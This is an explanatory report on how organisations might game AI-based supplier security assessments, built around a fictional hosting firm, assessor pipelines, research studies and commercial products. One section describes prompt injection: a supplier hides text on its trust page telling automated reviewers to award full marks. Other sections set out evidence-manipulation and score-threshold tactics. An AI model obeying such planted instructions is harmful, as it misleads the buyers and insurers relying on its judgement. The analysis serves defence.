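# Can organisations game AI-based security assessments?

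## What an AI-based security assessment reads, and what counts as gaming it

An AI-based security assessment is a judgement or score of an organisation's security, based on evidence that a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose) reads and weighs. Buyers use these assessments to vet suppliers, and insurers use them to decide whom to cover. Rating firms use them to produce scores that they sell to both. Much of the evidence comes from the organisation's public footprint, which is everything an outsider can observe about it, including its web pages and network services, news reports and forum posts. The organisation wrote a good part of this material itself and has an interest in the result.

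### Why outsiders assess an organisation's security

A company that buys hosting or payroll software usually gives the seller some of its data or a way into its network, so the seller's security weaknesses also put the buyer at risk. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how attackers stole a supplier's credentials, used them to enter the network of the US retailer Target and exposed the card details of about 40 million customers. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that third-party involvement rose by 60%, to 48% of breaches.

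Financial regulators now require supplier checks. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) lists the US banking agencies and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority among the bodies with such rules, and cites 2023 US guidance that calls for checks in proportion to the risk of each relationship. Governments check their suppliers too. Nextgov's *GSA Introduces Vendor Risk Assessment Program in Draft Solicitation* (2021) described a plan by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, to monitor critical vendors using classified and unclassified sources. Under current GSA rules, a contracting officer who finds a supply chain risk that nobody can reasonably mitigate may remove the product or terminate the contract (GSA, 2026). Insurers can also reject applicants. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance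 industry research body, reports that Allianz declined to cover a financial firm because the firm's endpoint and network protection was inadequate.

For about twenty years the usual instrument was the questionnaire. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, traces its spread to a standard form of 2005 and counts 5 to 15 hours of work for each one a supplier fills in. The answers describe one moment, and the buyer can rarely check them. Lee wrote for Vanta, a vendor with an interest in replacing questionnaires, but Edwards and colleagues make much the same complaint about questionnaires and audits alike: they are hard to quantify, lack objectivity and may be out of date. (Jacobs worked at the rating firm BitSight when they did the study, so this is not a disinterested view either.)

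An audit at least involves an outside reviewer, who issues an attestation, a statement that the organisation meets a standard. Service companies commonly get a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines their controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls at one date, and a Type II report covers how they operated over a period. Even when the report is honest, a supplier can hold excellent attestations while one customer's own account has weak settings, as *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* points out.

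Security ratings were meant to avoid relying on what suppliers say about themselves. A rating is a score computed by observing an organisation's internet-facing systems from outside, without its cooperation. Edwards and colleagues used 3.2 billion BitSight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations, all from 2015, and found that faulty encryption settings, exposed insecure services and peer-to-peer file sharing were associated with higher rates of infection by botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, values such scans because they show how controls operate in practice and spare the applicant a long form.

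Insurers have nonetheless been slow to rely on external security scores. The Geneva Association presents an analysis by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, based on data from one large US broker. In 2021 and 2022, a firm's own survey answers predicted whether it obtained cover, but its external score did not. This may be partly because only large insurers had access to the scores. External scores may still be the better guide to future claims, but scans reveal little or nothing about a company's continuity plan, staff training programme or cloud system layout.

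Companies do write about those things on their websites and in documents, which a language model can read. Help Net Security's *Scytale expands vendor risk management with AI-powered TPRM tools* (2026) announces a product that fills in a supplier's profile from its website, documents and trust page (where a company lists its security controls and certifications for customers), then computes a risk score and updates it as new information arrives. *Trustero automates vendor document reviews with human approval* (2026), another Help Net Security product announcement, quotes an executive who wants the customer's staff to spend their time on "the approval decision, not the analysis". A person still signs off, but may never open the pages behind the recommendation.

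### The five stages of an assessor

The assessor is the pipeline that gathers evidence and produces the score, including its model, its search tools and any human reviewer. Designs differ, but most of the work falls into five stages, which are identifying the organisation, searching, extracting text, judging each item and combining the judgements. The United Nations University (UNU) has documented its own assessor in enough detail to show how each stage can work. UNU built the tool to apply its vendor policy at scale and, according to its *Vanguard-MAS*, keeps human review in the process.

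Marlpit Hosting is a fictional company that rents servers to small businesses. Its encryption is sound, but it is slow to install patches. It has a SOC 2 Type I report. Four years ago, an intruder copied part of its customer database. A chain of clinics is thinking of storing patient records with Marlpit and uses an AI-based assessor to evaluate the company's security.

The assessor first has to establish which names, domains and network addresses belong to Marlpit. Edwards and colleagues describe how BitSight did this by hand. A researcher found the company's main domain, searched media reports and financial filings for subsidiaries, then consulted internet registries and routing data for the addresses allocated to each. A second researcher checked the result. Security incidents are so unevenly spread that one wrongly assigned incident can change an assessment. Marlpit chooses the company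 name under which it registers its servers, so it could move the oldest ones to a subsidiary with an unrelated name. An assessor that missed the connection would leave those servers out and score a cleaner company than the one the clinics would be dealing with. A hosting firm can also be wrongly marked down for a customer's neglected machine that sits in its address range.

For each requirement, UNU's tool in its standard mode then sends four search queries, two across the whole web and two confined to the supplier's own site. In its more structured mode it chooses sources by topic, searching the supplier's documents for questions about encryption and data retention and third-party sources for questions about past incidents. In this mode, Marlpit therefore supplies every page that a search about encryption can return. It has much less control over what a search about its breach returns, though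 it can issue press releases, fill in directory entries and encourage customers to post reviews, all of which may appear in the results.

In the third stage, software fetches the pages and reduces them to text, and a model turns the text into separate claims, each with a supporting quotation. Marlpit controls what its server sends. The company can state a fact in a plain sentence or put it in an image that the software skips. It can also block automated visitors, or include text that the software extracts but no human visitor would notice.

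The assessor has to decide whether each claim is credible and how much weight to give it. In the simplest arrangement, a model gives a single score to a set of answers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) has models read a business partner's answers to security questions and rate the risk from 0 to 10. UNU's tool instead gives each claim a confidence value between 0 and 1, adding 0.2 if the claim comes from the supplier's own domain and 0.1 if it comes from a security news site. The largest bonus therefore goes to the source with the strongest motive to exaggerate, although Marlpit does know its own backup schedule best. The tool also treats a certification claim on the supplier's own domain as authoritative. To offset this, it searches for breaches and lawsuits that would undercut the favourable findings. At this stage Marlpit influences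 how its claims are worded, which documents it offers in support and whether different pages appear to agree.

Finally the assessor combines the judgements. UNU's tool checks each topic against two or three criteria, and the overall capability score comes to the share of criteria verified, multiplied by five. Suppose the clinics' assessor uses that rule with 50 criteria. If it verifies 39 of them for Marlpit, the score is

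39 ÷ 50 × 5 = 3.9,

which falls in the "medium" band. With 40 the score is 4.0, and the band is "high". For a service that holds health records, that step moves the initial risk from high to medium in UNU's matrix. One more paragraph on a policy page could be enough. Marlpit cannot touch the formula, but it can work out which missing criterion would be cheapest to satisfy. The tool has some protection against this: it flags borderline scores, and serious adverse findings can still worsen the final risk level.

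Under the same arithmetic, a criterion with no public evidence adds nothing to the score, so a secure company that publishes little can score below a weaker one that publishes a lot. UNU's reports label such gaps as missing evidence rather than proven weakness and turn them into follow-up questions for the supplier, but the gaps still lower the score.

### Where gaming begins

Gaming means raising the score without a matching improvement in security. If Marlpit starts to patch its servers within a week and publishes the fact, its score should rise, and this isn't gaming. Buyers and insurers hope their assessments will lead to such improvements.

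Selective disclosure is harder to classify because every statement in it is true. Marlpit might write "SOC 2" on its trust page and leave out that the report is a Type I, so that a reader assumes an auditor watched the controls operate for months. A false claim goes further, as when Marlpit announces a yearly penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists) that never took place. Both work by misleading the assessor about Marlpit. An attack on the model itself exploits how the software processes text to produce a mark that the evidence would not support, and it can do so without misleading the assessor about Marlpit.

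Most real cases are less clear-cut than this. Suppose Marlpit has encrypted its customers' data for years but mentions this only in one vague line of a long legal document. It rewrites the line as a clear statement under its own heading, the model finds it, and the score goes up. This is not gaming, even though Marlpit's security did not change that day, because the score now reflects a real improvement that the assessor had missed. Companies already receive advice of this kind. Orbiq warns in a company blog post that AI agents vetting vendors discount stale or unsourced evidence and treat contradictions between a firm's own pages as a sign of risk. The rewrite becomes gaming if the new wording overstates the practice, for instance by replacing a narrower phrase with "all customer data" while the backups remain unencrypted.

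Removing an old breach notice counts as gaming, at least when it raises the score. Marlpit may have decent reasons to tidy its site, and after some years it may have no duty to keep the notice up, but the clinics asked about past incidents and now get a less complete answer. How much the deletion achieves depends on who else recorded the breach. An assessor that checks news reports and regulators' records will find a widely reported breach anyway. For a small firm, the notice may be the only public trace, and UNU's tool rejects a finding whose source page no longer exists. Deletion can also backfire, because a notice often describes the repairs, and UNU's tool does not mark a supplier down for a breach it judges adequately repaired.

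The third case concerns a security contact file, a short text file at a standard location on a website that gives researchers an address for reporting flaws. Marlpit adds one, and nobody reads the mailbox. A check for the file succeeds, but a researcher who reports a flaw gets no reply. This is gaming if the assessor awards credit for the file, even if Marlpit was merely careless. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that most of the outside signals they measured are unlikely to cause infections by themselves, and serve as indicators of how mature an organisation's security is. That assumption makes cases like Marlpit's possible, because an organisation can produce an indicator without having mature security.

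### Prompt injection and evidence manipulation

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no fully reliable way to keep the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to treat text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, Marlpit could add a passage to its trust page telling automated reviewers to record full marks for patching. If the model complied, Marlpit would gain the marks without offering any evidence about its patching.

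Evidence manipulation is planting, shaping or withholding apparent facts so that a model following its proper instructions reaches the wrong conclusion. The invented penetration test is an example. The model looks for evidence of testing, as the clinics asked, finds a clear statement on the company's own site and gives credit for it. Omitting the report type and deleting the breach notice are also evidence manipulation, because they withhold facts.

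A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine a careful person reading the same page. The invented test would probably fool them too, but the passage addressed to automated reviewers would make them suspicious of Marlpit. The difference matters for defence, because a model that ignored every instruction in a web page would still be misled by the invented test.

### What the organisation controls

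A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker is the assessed organisation. It fully controls its own site, including the wording, structure and files, what its servers return to each visitor, and what gets removed. It can read whatever the assessor's operator publishes about the scoring rules. It may also be able to rent a similar AI model and test drafts of its trust page on it before publishing.

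Marlpit does not control the search engine or the model. It cannot choose which pages a query returns or their order, and it cannot see or change the instructions the clinics gave their assessor. This threat model covers only what an organisation can achieve through the material an assessor reads, so it excludes other possible crimes: breaking into the assessor, bribing the reviewer and tampering with the model's training.

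The rest of the web lies between these two, and Marlpit's influence over it varies. Marlpit can write its own entry in a business directory almost word for word. It can post on a forum under an assumed name, which carries less risk of blame than a false statement on its own site, though moderators may delete the post. A journalist may use part of a press release and ignore the rest. Marlpit has little influence over a regulator's record of the breach, because it can ask for a correction but the regulator decides whether to make it.

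## Systems that score organisations from public data

Scoring systems draw on different public data about an organisation, so Marlpit's chances of influencing its score depend on which system the clinics use. They also depend on whether the language model in that system sets the risk rating itself or only supplies one input to a formula.

### GEN-TPRM

*GEN-TPRM* (Asili and Bahtiyar, 2025) describes a system that rates a supplier without access to the company's internal information, using public indicators such as breach disclosures, regulatory penalties and CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws). For each question about a particular risk, software retrieves relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which answers the question. The scoring follows ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security, and risk thresholds from the research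 firm Gartner.

The system pairs the language model with a logistic regression classifier trained on past security cases. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a sum *s*, and turns that sum into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

In an example with invented weights, every supplier starts at −2, a past breach adds 1.5 and a known unpatched flaw adds 1. Marlpit has both, so *s* is 0.5 and the estimated risk is 62%. If the model misses the breach and outputs that there was none, *s* falls to −1 and the estimated risk to 27%. The classifier calculates the risk correctly from its inputs in both cases, so anyone who wants to game a system of this design can do it by influencing those inputs, without changing the formula.

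Asili and Bahtiyar tried their system on 100 well-known vendors. Their abstract gives no accuracy figure and does not mention adversarial input, meaning material prepared to mislead the system. Well-known vendors are also easier to assess, because journalists and regulators write about them. A search for a small hosting firm may return little except the firm's own pages.

### Scoring the Unscorables

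*Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) focuses mainly on small firms. Network scans need a list of the internet addresses an organisation owns, and a small company that rents its computing from Amazon or Microsoft may own none. Nearly every company has a website, however, so the researchers, one of whom works for a risk analytics firm, tried to predict security incidents from companies' websites.

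The crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, opens a site's home page, nine other pages chosen at random and up to nine whose links contain the word "privacy". It checks each page for traces of known software, such as the name of a script or a field in a cookie. It found 55 technologies on the site of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Each technology or version becomes a yes-or-no feature, and other features count the technologies of each kind, for a total of 1,013 features.

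The scoring step uses XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Sarabi and colleagues trained it on the websites of organisations with reported incidents in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 817 came from the VERIS Community Database, a public record of security incidents, and 931 from a list of ransomware victims kept by the company BlackFog. For comparison, they used 3,971 sites with no known incident. The output is a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning higher risk.

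Accuracy here means the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen victim higher than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing would achieve 50%. The model reached 92.3% on the VERIS incidents, 86.7% on the ransomware victims and 89.2% on both together. With a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of non-victims, it correctly flags 87.5% of the VERIS victims and 75.5% of the ransomware victims.

These figures partly reflect what kind of organisation appears in each list. Schools and universities are so common among the VERIS victims that a model given only an organisation's industry scored 90.7%. Adding the website features raised this to 94.9%, so the features carry some information, but less than readers might infer from the headline figure. The crawler also visited the sites after the incidents, when some victims may have rebuilt them. Repeating the test with archived pages from before the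 incidents gave lower accuracy, which the researchers attributed to gaps in the archive.

Sarabi and colleagues state that the link between features and risk is correlational, not causal, so an organisation could improve its score without fixing its security problems. On average, using Cloudflare's network service lowers the estimated risk, and using an advertising tool called Simpli.fi raises it. Marlpit could adopt Cloudflare and drop Simpli.fi within a week while leaving its customers' servers unpatched. Some of the improvement would be genuine, since Cloudflare does filter attacks on a website. The paper doesn't show how far the score would move, because the published influence of each feature is an average over many sites, and in a model made of decision trees the effect of one feature depends on the others.

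The paper's section on robustness covers only changes in the data. A model trained on the 2022 and 2023 ransomware victims did about as well on victims from the first seven months of 2024, and models did worse when trained on one list of incidents and tested on the other. The researchers did not alter a website to see whether its score would fall.

A language model has only a small part in this system. A chatbot reads the home page to find the organisation's name and place it in one of 20 industry sectors. The sector is an input to the score, so the wording of the home page has some influence. Information companies are more common among the non-victims than among the victims, so a firm that runs online courses would probably look safer if its home page led the chatbot to class it as a software business. The page might do this without making any false statements. The chatbot already makes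 such errors when nobody is trying to cause them. For example, it classed several health insurers as health care providers.

*An OSINT-driven architecture for digital asset discovery and risk evaluation*, by Babenko, Kolesnikova and colleagues, describes a system that scores organisations from domain registrations, encryption certificates and DNS records, which link domain names to network addresses. It does not use a language model. The researchers claim 93.3% accuracy across 3,800 organisations, but this figure may be unreliable because several of the paper's table captions do not match the tables. They also report false alarms for 21.8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees, against 11.3% of the largest. Unlike the other studies, the paper mentions deliberate manipulation. If a model keeps learning from new data, attackers can craft inputs that corrupt what it learns, which the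 researchers call an unsolved problem. This threat is different from a company tidying up its own website before an assessment.

### Language models as raters

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, the language model sets the rating itself. The researchers wrote 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a list of recommended security measures from the Center for Internet Security. They then wrote answers for one imaginary technology company, making them mostly favourable with a few weaknesses, like the answers they had found real suppliers give. Five models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) rated each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk) in five separate conversations. Fifty people who work in technology or security rated the same answers. None of the material was public, but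 suppliers write questionnaire answers, like trust pages, to make a good impression.

The models' average rating was 1.94 and the people's was 3.60. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87. The models' ratings ranged from 1.50 for DeepSeek, the most lenient, to 2.92 for ChatGPT, the strictest.

The two groups did tend to agree on which answers were more worrying. The correlation between their ratings was 0.81, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell exactly together. But all 18 answers belong to the same company, so this figure does not show that a model can tell a secure supplier from an insecure one. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave the models sets of answers that were all "yes", all "no" or mixed. They report that the ratings were coherent but give no numbers.

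The language models were more lenient than the study's 50 participants. The researchers conclude that the models underestimate risk, but this goes further than their evidence. An imaginary company has no true level of risk, only 21 of the participants worked in information security, and the participants disagreed widely among themselves. Even so, a lenient assessor benefits a supplier that wants to look good.

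Two of the answers suggest how a supplier might exploit this. In the answer on software inventory, the company admits that its list covers about 85% of its software and that staff update it by hand. Both groups gave this answer their highest average rating, 5.5 from the people and about 4.3 from the models. The answer on penetration testing is that specialised teams regularly test critical systems, with no date, tester's name or result. The people gave it 3.3 and the models about 1.5. A precise admission seems to hurt a supplier more than a vague assurance, in which case Marlpit would do better to leave out the figure, but the two answers concern different subjects and the researchers did not test the same answer with and without the figure. They also included no deliberately false answers.

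### Assessors in commercial use

Some companies already sell assessments that rely on language models. Cloudflare scores software applications from 1 to 5, using a method similar to the one Marlpit faces. Crawlers collect public material such as privacy policies and compliance documents, AI extracts the facts and computes the score, and human analysts review the result. A vendor that considers its score wrong can send in further documents. This mostly corrects scores that are too low, because a vendor whose score is too high has no reason to complain.

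Cloudflare also publishes its scoring rules. One point depends on whether the vendor has a trust or security page, runs a bug bounty programme (which pays researchers for reporting flaws) and is open about incidents. A vendor that has had a recent serious breach loses the whole point. Up to 0.8 points depend on financial strength, so a well-funded vendor can score higher than a start-up with the same security. Marlpit could write a trust page in a day. An analyst can easily confirm that the page exists, but would need other evidence to check whether Marlpit does what the page says.

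The large rating firms describe a narrower role for language models. Bitsight (2026) uses Google's Gemini models to summarise SOC 2 reports and to match audit reports and questionnaires against security standards. Customers choose which documents to upload and can switch these features off. The datasheet covers only features that work on customers' data, so it does not show whether a language model helps produce the Bitsight rating. According to Bitsight's *AI Is Not the Destination—It's the Catalyst*, users can see which controls a supplier meets and where the evidence appears in the document. This makes it easier to notice when a model has misread a report, but not when the report itself is wrong.

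SecurityScorecard offers ten AI agents built on other companies' models, one of which looks for gaps in suppliers' questionnaire answers. In its announcement, the company promises that the agents work "without manual intervention" and later adds that all AI actions require human approval. The announcement does not state whether a language model contributes to the company's ratings. SiliconANGLE's *SecurityScorecard debuts TITAN AI to reduce supply chain breaches* (2026) reported the March 2026 launch of a broader platform, which SecurityScorecard claims cuts manual work by more than 90%, partly by automating questionnaires.

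UpGuard combines automated scans with public data, evidence from the vendor and AI analysis. Its AI also matches the contents of uploaded security documents to individual control checks, and UpGuard reports that customers reject fewer than 0.2% of these findings in the assessments they publish. The rate may be low because the findings match the documents, or because customers approve them without looking closely. Even a customer who compared a finding with the document would accept a finding that accurately repeated a false claim.

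Buyers are also building their own assessors. *AgraBOT* (2024) presents a system that uses a supplier's SOC 2 reports, policies and questionnaires to answer assessment questions, and claims that it cuts the work from days to minutes. In the slides for *Building and Auditing an AI-Enabled Third Party Security Program*, Apte teaches internal auditors how to set up a chain of agents. One agent gathers information from the web and the vendor's security portal, another analyses the risk, and a third drafts a report for a human analyst to check. Apte estimates that AI saves 8 to 12 hours per assessment. The slides do not show how many organisations run such a system.

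In one of Apte's examples, an AI agent uses a supplier's own website to confirm an alert that the supplier was breached. This works when the supplier has admitted the breach, but the agent could find no confirmation if the supplier stays silent. Apte's audit checklist covers whether the agent's sources are reliable and whether people can trace and override its decisions, but it has no item on text written to mislead the agent.

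Snyk's *vendor-cyber-risk-analyst* (2026), an automated security audit, identified that risk in a similar tool. The tool is an agent skill, a package of instructions that equips an AI agent for a particular job, in this case assessing vendors. Snyk gave it a medium risk level because vendors' questionnaire answers and supporting documents enter the model's input and could contain prompt injection. Snyk did not try an attack, so the audit does not show whether the agent would obey injected instructions.

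### Who controls the inputs

The table sorts these systems' inputs by who controls them. User-generated content means pages that the public can write to, such as forum threads and Wikipedia articles.

| Who controls the input | Examples | Systems that use it | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Questionnaire answers, policies, trust page, wording of the home page | *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Cloudflare, UpGuard, Sarabi and colleagues (sector only) | Write, reword or delete it |
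| The public | User-generated content, customer reviews | Any assessor that searches the whole web, such as UNU's | Post under another name or encourage others to post |
| An independent body | Regulatory penalties, certifications, audit reports, CVE entries | Asili and Bahtiyar, Cloudflare, Bitsight | Choose the auditor, ask for corrections |
| Direct measurement | Website technologies, DNS records, certificates, network scans | Sarabi and colleagues, Babenko and colleagues, UpGuard | Change what its systems show to outsiders |

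How easily a company can influence an input depends partly on where the assessor finds it. An auditor writes the SOC 2 report, but Marlpit hires the auditor and supplies the file. If the assessor reads only the words "SOC 2" on Marlpit's trust page, it is relying on Marlpit's word. Similarly, a regulator's own register is an independent record of a penalty, but a blog post by the penalised company gives only that company's account. GEN-TPRM's indicators are therefore harder to influence than a trust page only if the retrieval step finds the original records.

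Direct measurement does not put an input beyond Marlpit's reach either. The assessor takes the reading, but Marlpit's servers produce what it reads.

### What neighbouring tasks can show

A direct test of gaming would change what one organisation publishes, leave its security as it was, and compare a working assessor's scores before and after. Neither the work by Sarabi and colleagues nor the CIS Controls study included such a test, and the abstract of GEN-TPRM and the rating firms' announcements do not mention one. Much of the evidence on manipulation comes from related tasks, such as product recommendation and the review of scientific papers.

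Such experiments can show that an attack is possible. A model receives text from a supplier's trust page in the same way as text from a product page. If a planted claim or hidden instruction changes its conclusion about a product, there is good reason to suspect that one could also change its conclusions about encryption or patching.

The size of the effect is much harder to carry over. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the manipulated material produced the result the attacker wanted. In many set-ups the model receives the manipulated page directly. A security assessor has to find the page first, and more steps follow after the model has read it:

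chance that the score rises = found × believed × counted × missed

Here "found" is the chance that the assessor retrieves the page, and "believed" the chance that the model then accepts the claim. "Counted" is the chance that an accepted claim is enough to change the score, and "missed" the chance that the human reviewer lets the change through. Suppose an experiment with product pages finds a success rate of 60%, and that the same rate holds for Marlpit's claim. If the other three chances are 50%, 50% and 80%, the score rises in

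0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12,

or 12% of assessments. These numbers are invented, and they could easily be higher for a claim on Marlpit's own site, which an assessor is almost certain to visit. Marlpit can also revise its page before each new assessment, while an experiment may count only one attempt.

The type of task also matters. A system that recommends products compares rivals, so a slight advantage can put one on top. Under a rule like UNU's, one more verified criterion matters little unless the supplier is near the edge of a band. Peer review is a closer match for tools that read uploaded documents, since both involve a model judging text that the interested party wrote or supplied. It is a poorer guide to an assessor that searches the whole web, where other sources may contradict the organisation's claims.

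Failed attacks need to be interpreted with the same care, because manipulation that fails against one model may work against another. Companies such as SecurityScorecard that build on other firms' models may also change which model their product uses.

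## How organisations adapted to earlier machine scoring

Software scored companies for years before language models began to read their trust pages, and two older kinds of scoring show how companies respond. Rating firms scan companies' networks from outside, and investors use software to analyse the reports that listed companies must file. The evidence on filings is much better, because filings are public and dated, while companies' dealings with rating firms are mostly private.

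### What a scan-based rating measures

A scan-based rating starts from a list of internet addresses that the rating firm believes belong to the company. By 2015 BitSight had matched 1.8 billion addresses to organisations, 42% of all those in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. Edwards and colleagues warn that such lists are never exact. Addresses change hands, and a company that moves its systems to a cloud provider looks smaller from outside while the provider looks larger.

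The rating firm then looks for signs of weakness at those addresses. Edwards and colleagues used three groups of signs. For file sharing, they collected the addresses that offered files through two large public BitTorrent directories, and counted the files shared per employee. Few companies need BitTorrent for their work, and earlier research had found malware in as many as 35% of the files. For encryption, they calculated what share of an organisation's encrypted services had outdated or badly configured software, and what share had faulty certificates, such as expired ones (a certificate is a file that a server uses to prove its identity). For network services, they sorted 21 common ones into 13 risky, 3 neutral and 5 reasonable, and calculated the share in each class. Telnet, which sends passwords as readable text, counts as risky.

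They compared these signs with botnet infections. The security firm Anubis Networks monitored 120 botnets, partly by registering the internet domains that infected machines try to contact. File sharing had a correlation of 0.725 with the infection rate, compared with only 0.14 to 0.18 for the encryption faults and risky services. Together, the signs explained a little under half of the variation in infection rates.

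The paper's most striking figure is that organisations with file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as otherwise similar organisations without it. By the paper's own equation, this holds for an organisation that shares one file per employee. But 90% of the file-sharing organisations shared fewer than 0.02 files per employee, and at that level the equation gives

318 × 0.02^0.841 ≈ 12.

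Twelve times is still a large difference, but organisations with infections did not have more configuration errors than those without. When the researchers analysed each industry separately, most of the weaker signs mattered in only a few of them.

Organisations with no faulty certificates had 14% fewer infections than those where a quarter of the certificates were faulty. Like most of the signs, certificate errors only indicate how mature a company's security is. Edwards and colleagues chose them partly because they are easy to fix. That makes sense unless companies fix them just to raise a score, since even a careless company can renew its certificates in an afternoon. Security ratings were new in 2015, so the data probably describe companies that were mostly not trying to improve their scores.

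### Repairing what the scanner sees

Krebs on Security (2018) reported that FICO, the company behind the most widely used US consumer credit score, had launched a cyber risk score. The article quotes Mike Lloyd of the security firm RedSeal, who compared such scores to judging a building's fire risk from "a photograph from across the street". A reader who worked in company security commented that their employer had bought SecurityScorecard's service to check its suppliers, then realised that other customers could see its own score. The reader now spent a great deal of time clearing the findings to make the company look good, while internal problems that the scanner could not detect remained.

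This is one anonymous comment that nobody can check, but the incentive it describes is plausible because customers see the score and not the internal problems. The commenter also complained of many false alarms. Correcting those raises the score without improving security, but it isn't gaming, because the score was wrong to begin with.

Marlpit has a similar choice. A scan can often detect which software version a public web server runs, but not the version of a database behind it. If Marlpit has time to patch only ten machines this month and wants a better rating, it will patch the public web servers, even if the clinics' records are in the databases.

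A score built on percentages can even improve when the company repairs nothing. Suppose Marlpit exposes ten services, of which four are risky, two neutral and four reasonable. It then opens ten more encrypted services that it doesn't need. The risky share falls from 40% to 20%, and the reasonable share rises from 40% to 70%. With the weights that Edwards and colleagues estimated, the predicted infection rate changes by a factor of

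e^(0.509 × (0.2 − 0.4) − 0.493 × (0.7 − 0.4)) ≈ 0.78.

The prediction is 22% better even though the four risky services are still open. This equation comes from a study and is not BitSight's commercial formula. A rating that uses the number of open risky services instead of their share would not have this weakness.

### Disputing the list of addresses

A company can also tell the rating firm that an address is not its own. Many of these disputes are honest. Other readers of Krebs on Security pointed out that a rating firm may count addresses a company no longer uses, or honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable on purpose to study intruders. Companies also make mistakes. One reader told a rating firm that several addresses on its list were inaccurate, then found that the internet registry still assigned them to the reader's company.

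A registry record shows who holds an address, but not always who maintains the machine. Marlpit rents servers to customers, so it can truthfully reply to many findings that a customer is responsible for the neglected server. From outside, the rating firm cannot easily tell those servers from Marlpit's own. If Marlpit added three of its own machines to the list of exceptions, the rating firm would have to ask for contracts or configuration records to detect it.

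The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (2022) set out how rating firms should handle such cases. The page lists 40 supporters, including BitSight, SecurityScorecard and large companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Any rated organisation, customer or not, may see its rating and the data that changes it. It may challenge the rating and send in corrected data, and the firm should mark the rating as disputed until the two sides settle the matter. Rating firms should also give customers reasonable notice of changes to their methods and explain how existing ratings may change.

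These rules are justified because a company can lose contracts over a mistaken rating and cannot correct data it has never seen. But the same openness lets a company see which repairs will raise its score. The principles give the buyer some protection, since the firm should change a rating only after validating the correction, and the "disputed" mark warns the buyer in the meantime. But they set no penalty for submitting false data. Neither the principles nor the Krebs article describes a company that won a better rating through a dishonest dispute, so it is unclear how often this happens.

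### Company filings and the 2011 word list

US listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. Investors increasingly use software to read them first. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used about 325,000 reports from 2004 to 2016 to test whether this changes how companies write.

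The study measured machine readership from the SEC's download logs. It counted downloads by known web crawlers and by any internet address that downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day, and included only downloads in the first seven days after publication. The expected machine readership of a new report was the average for that company's reports over the four quarters before it was filed. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. A download does not prove that a program analysed the text, but five of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

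Companies that expected more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process, for example by using tables that a program can recognise as tables and fewer unusual characters. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads by people had no such association.

Organisations also changed the wording of their reports. Investors' programs often judge a report's tone by counting negative words. An older list of these words, from a Harvard psychological dictionary, includes some that are neutral in a set of accounts, such as "liability". In 2011 the researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial writing. It became the leading list for such programs, so an important part of the scoring rule was, in effect, public.

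After 2011, companies with more machine readers used fewer words from the new list. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 percentage points in these words' share of the text, or about 10 fewer per 10,000 words, compared with an average of 163. Across all companies, words such as "misstatement", "restatement", "declined" and "alleged" became 10% to 35% less frequent. Companies with more machine readers did not cut back on words from the Harvard list, and by one estimate they used slightly more. Cao and colleagues suspect that managers replaced words on the new list with synonyms from the Harvard list.

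### Did machine readers cause the change?

Cao and colleagues offer several reasons to think that machine readers, rather than the end of the financial crisis, led companies to drop gloomy words after 2011. The gap between the two word lists moved in parallel for companies with many machine readers and companies with few up to 2010, and then the two groups diverged. The publication date of an academic paper depends on a slow and unpredictable review process, so it is unlikely to have coincided with another change that affected only one group. The result also held when the researchers allowed for forced departures of chief executives, corrections to past accounts and corporate restructurings, all of which give a company bad news to report.

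The differences between companies are consistent with companies avoiding the listed words deliberately. Companies that were about to raise a lot of money avoided them more, as they had more to gain from a favourable reading. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less, because sounding too optimistic could hurt them more.

The date is a less precise cutoff than the argument suggests, because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009. A second test partly makes up for this. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that judges words in the context of their sentence. Over the following year, companies with more AI-equipped investors cut the share of sentences that BERT classed as negative in the section where management discusses its results. The test covers only 2016 to 2019, but it suggests that companies adapt to software that judges words in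 context as well as to word lists.

Using fewer negative words improves a tone score by definition, but it is harder to tell whether anyone was misled. Cao and colleagues found that the word list became worse at predicting share prices after 2011. This is consistent with companies learning to avoid the words, but trading signals often fade after publication because investors act on them.

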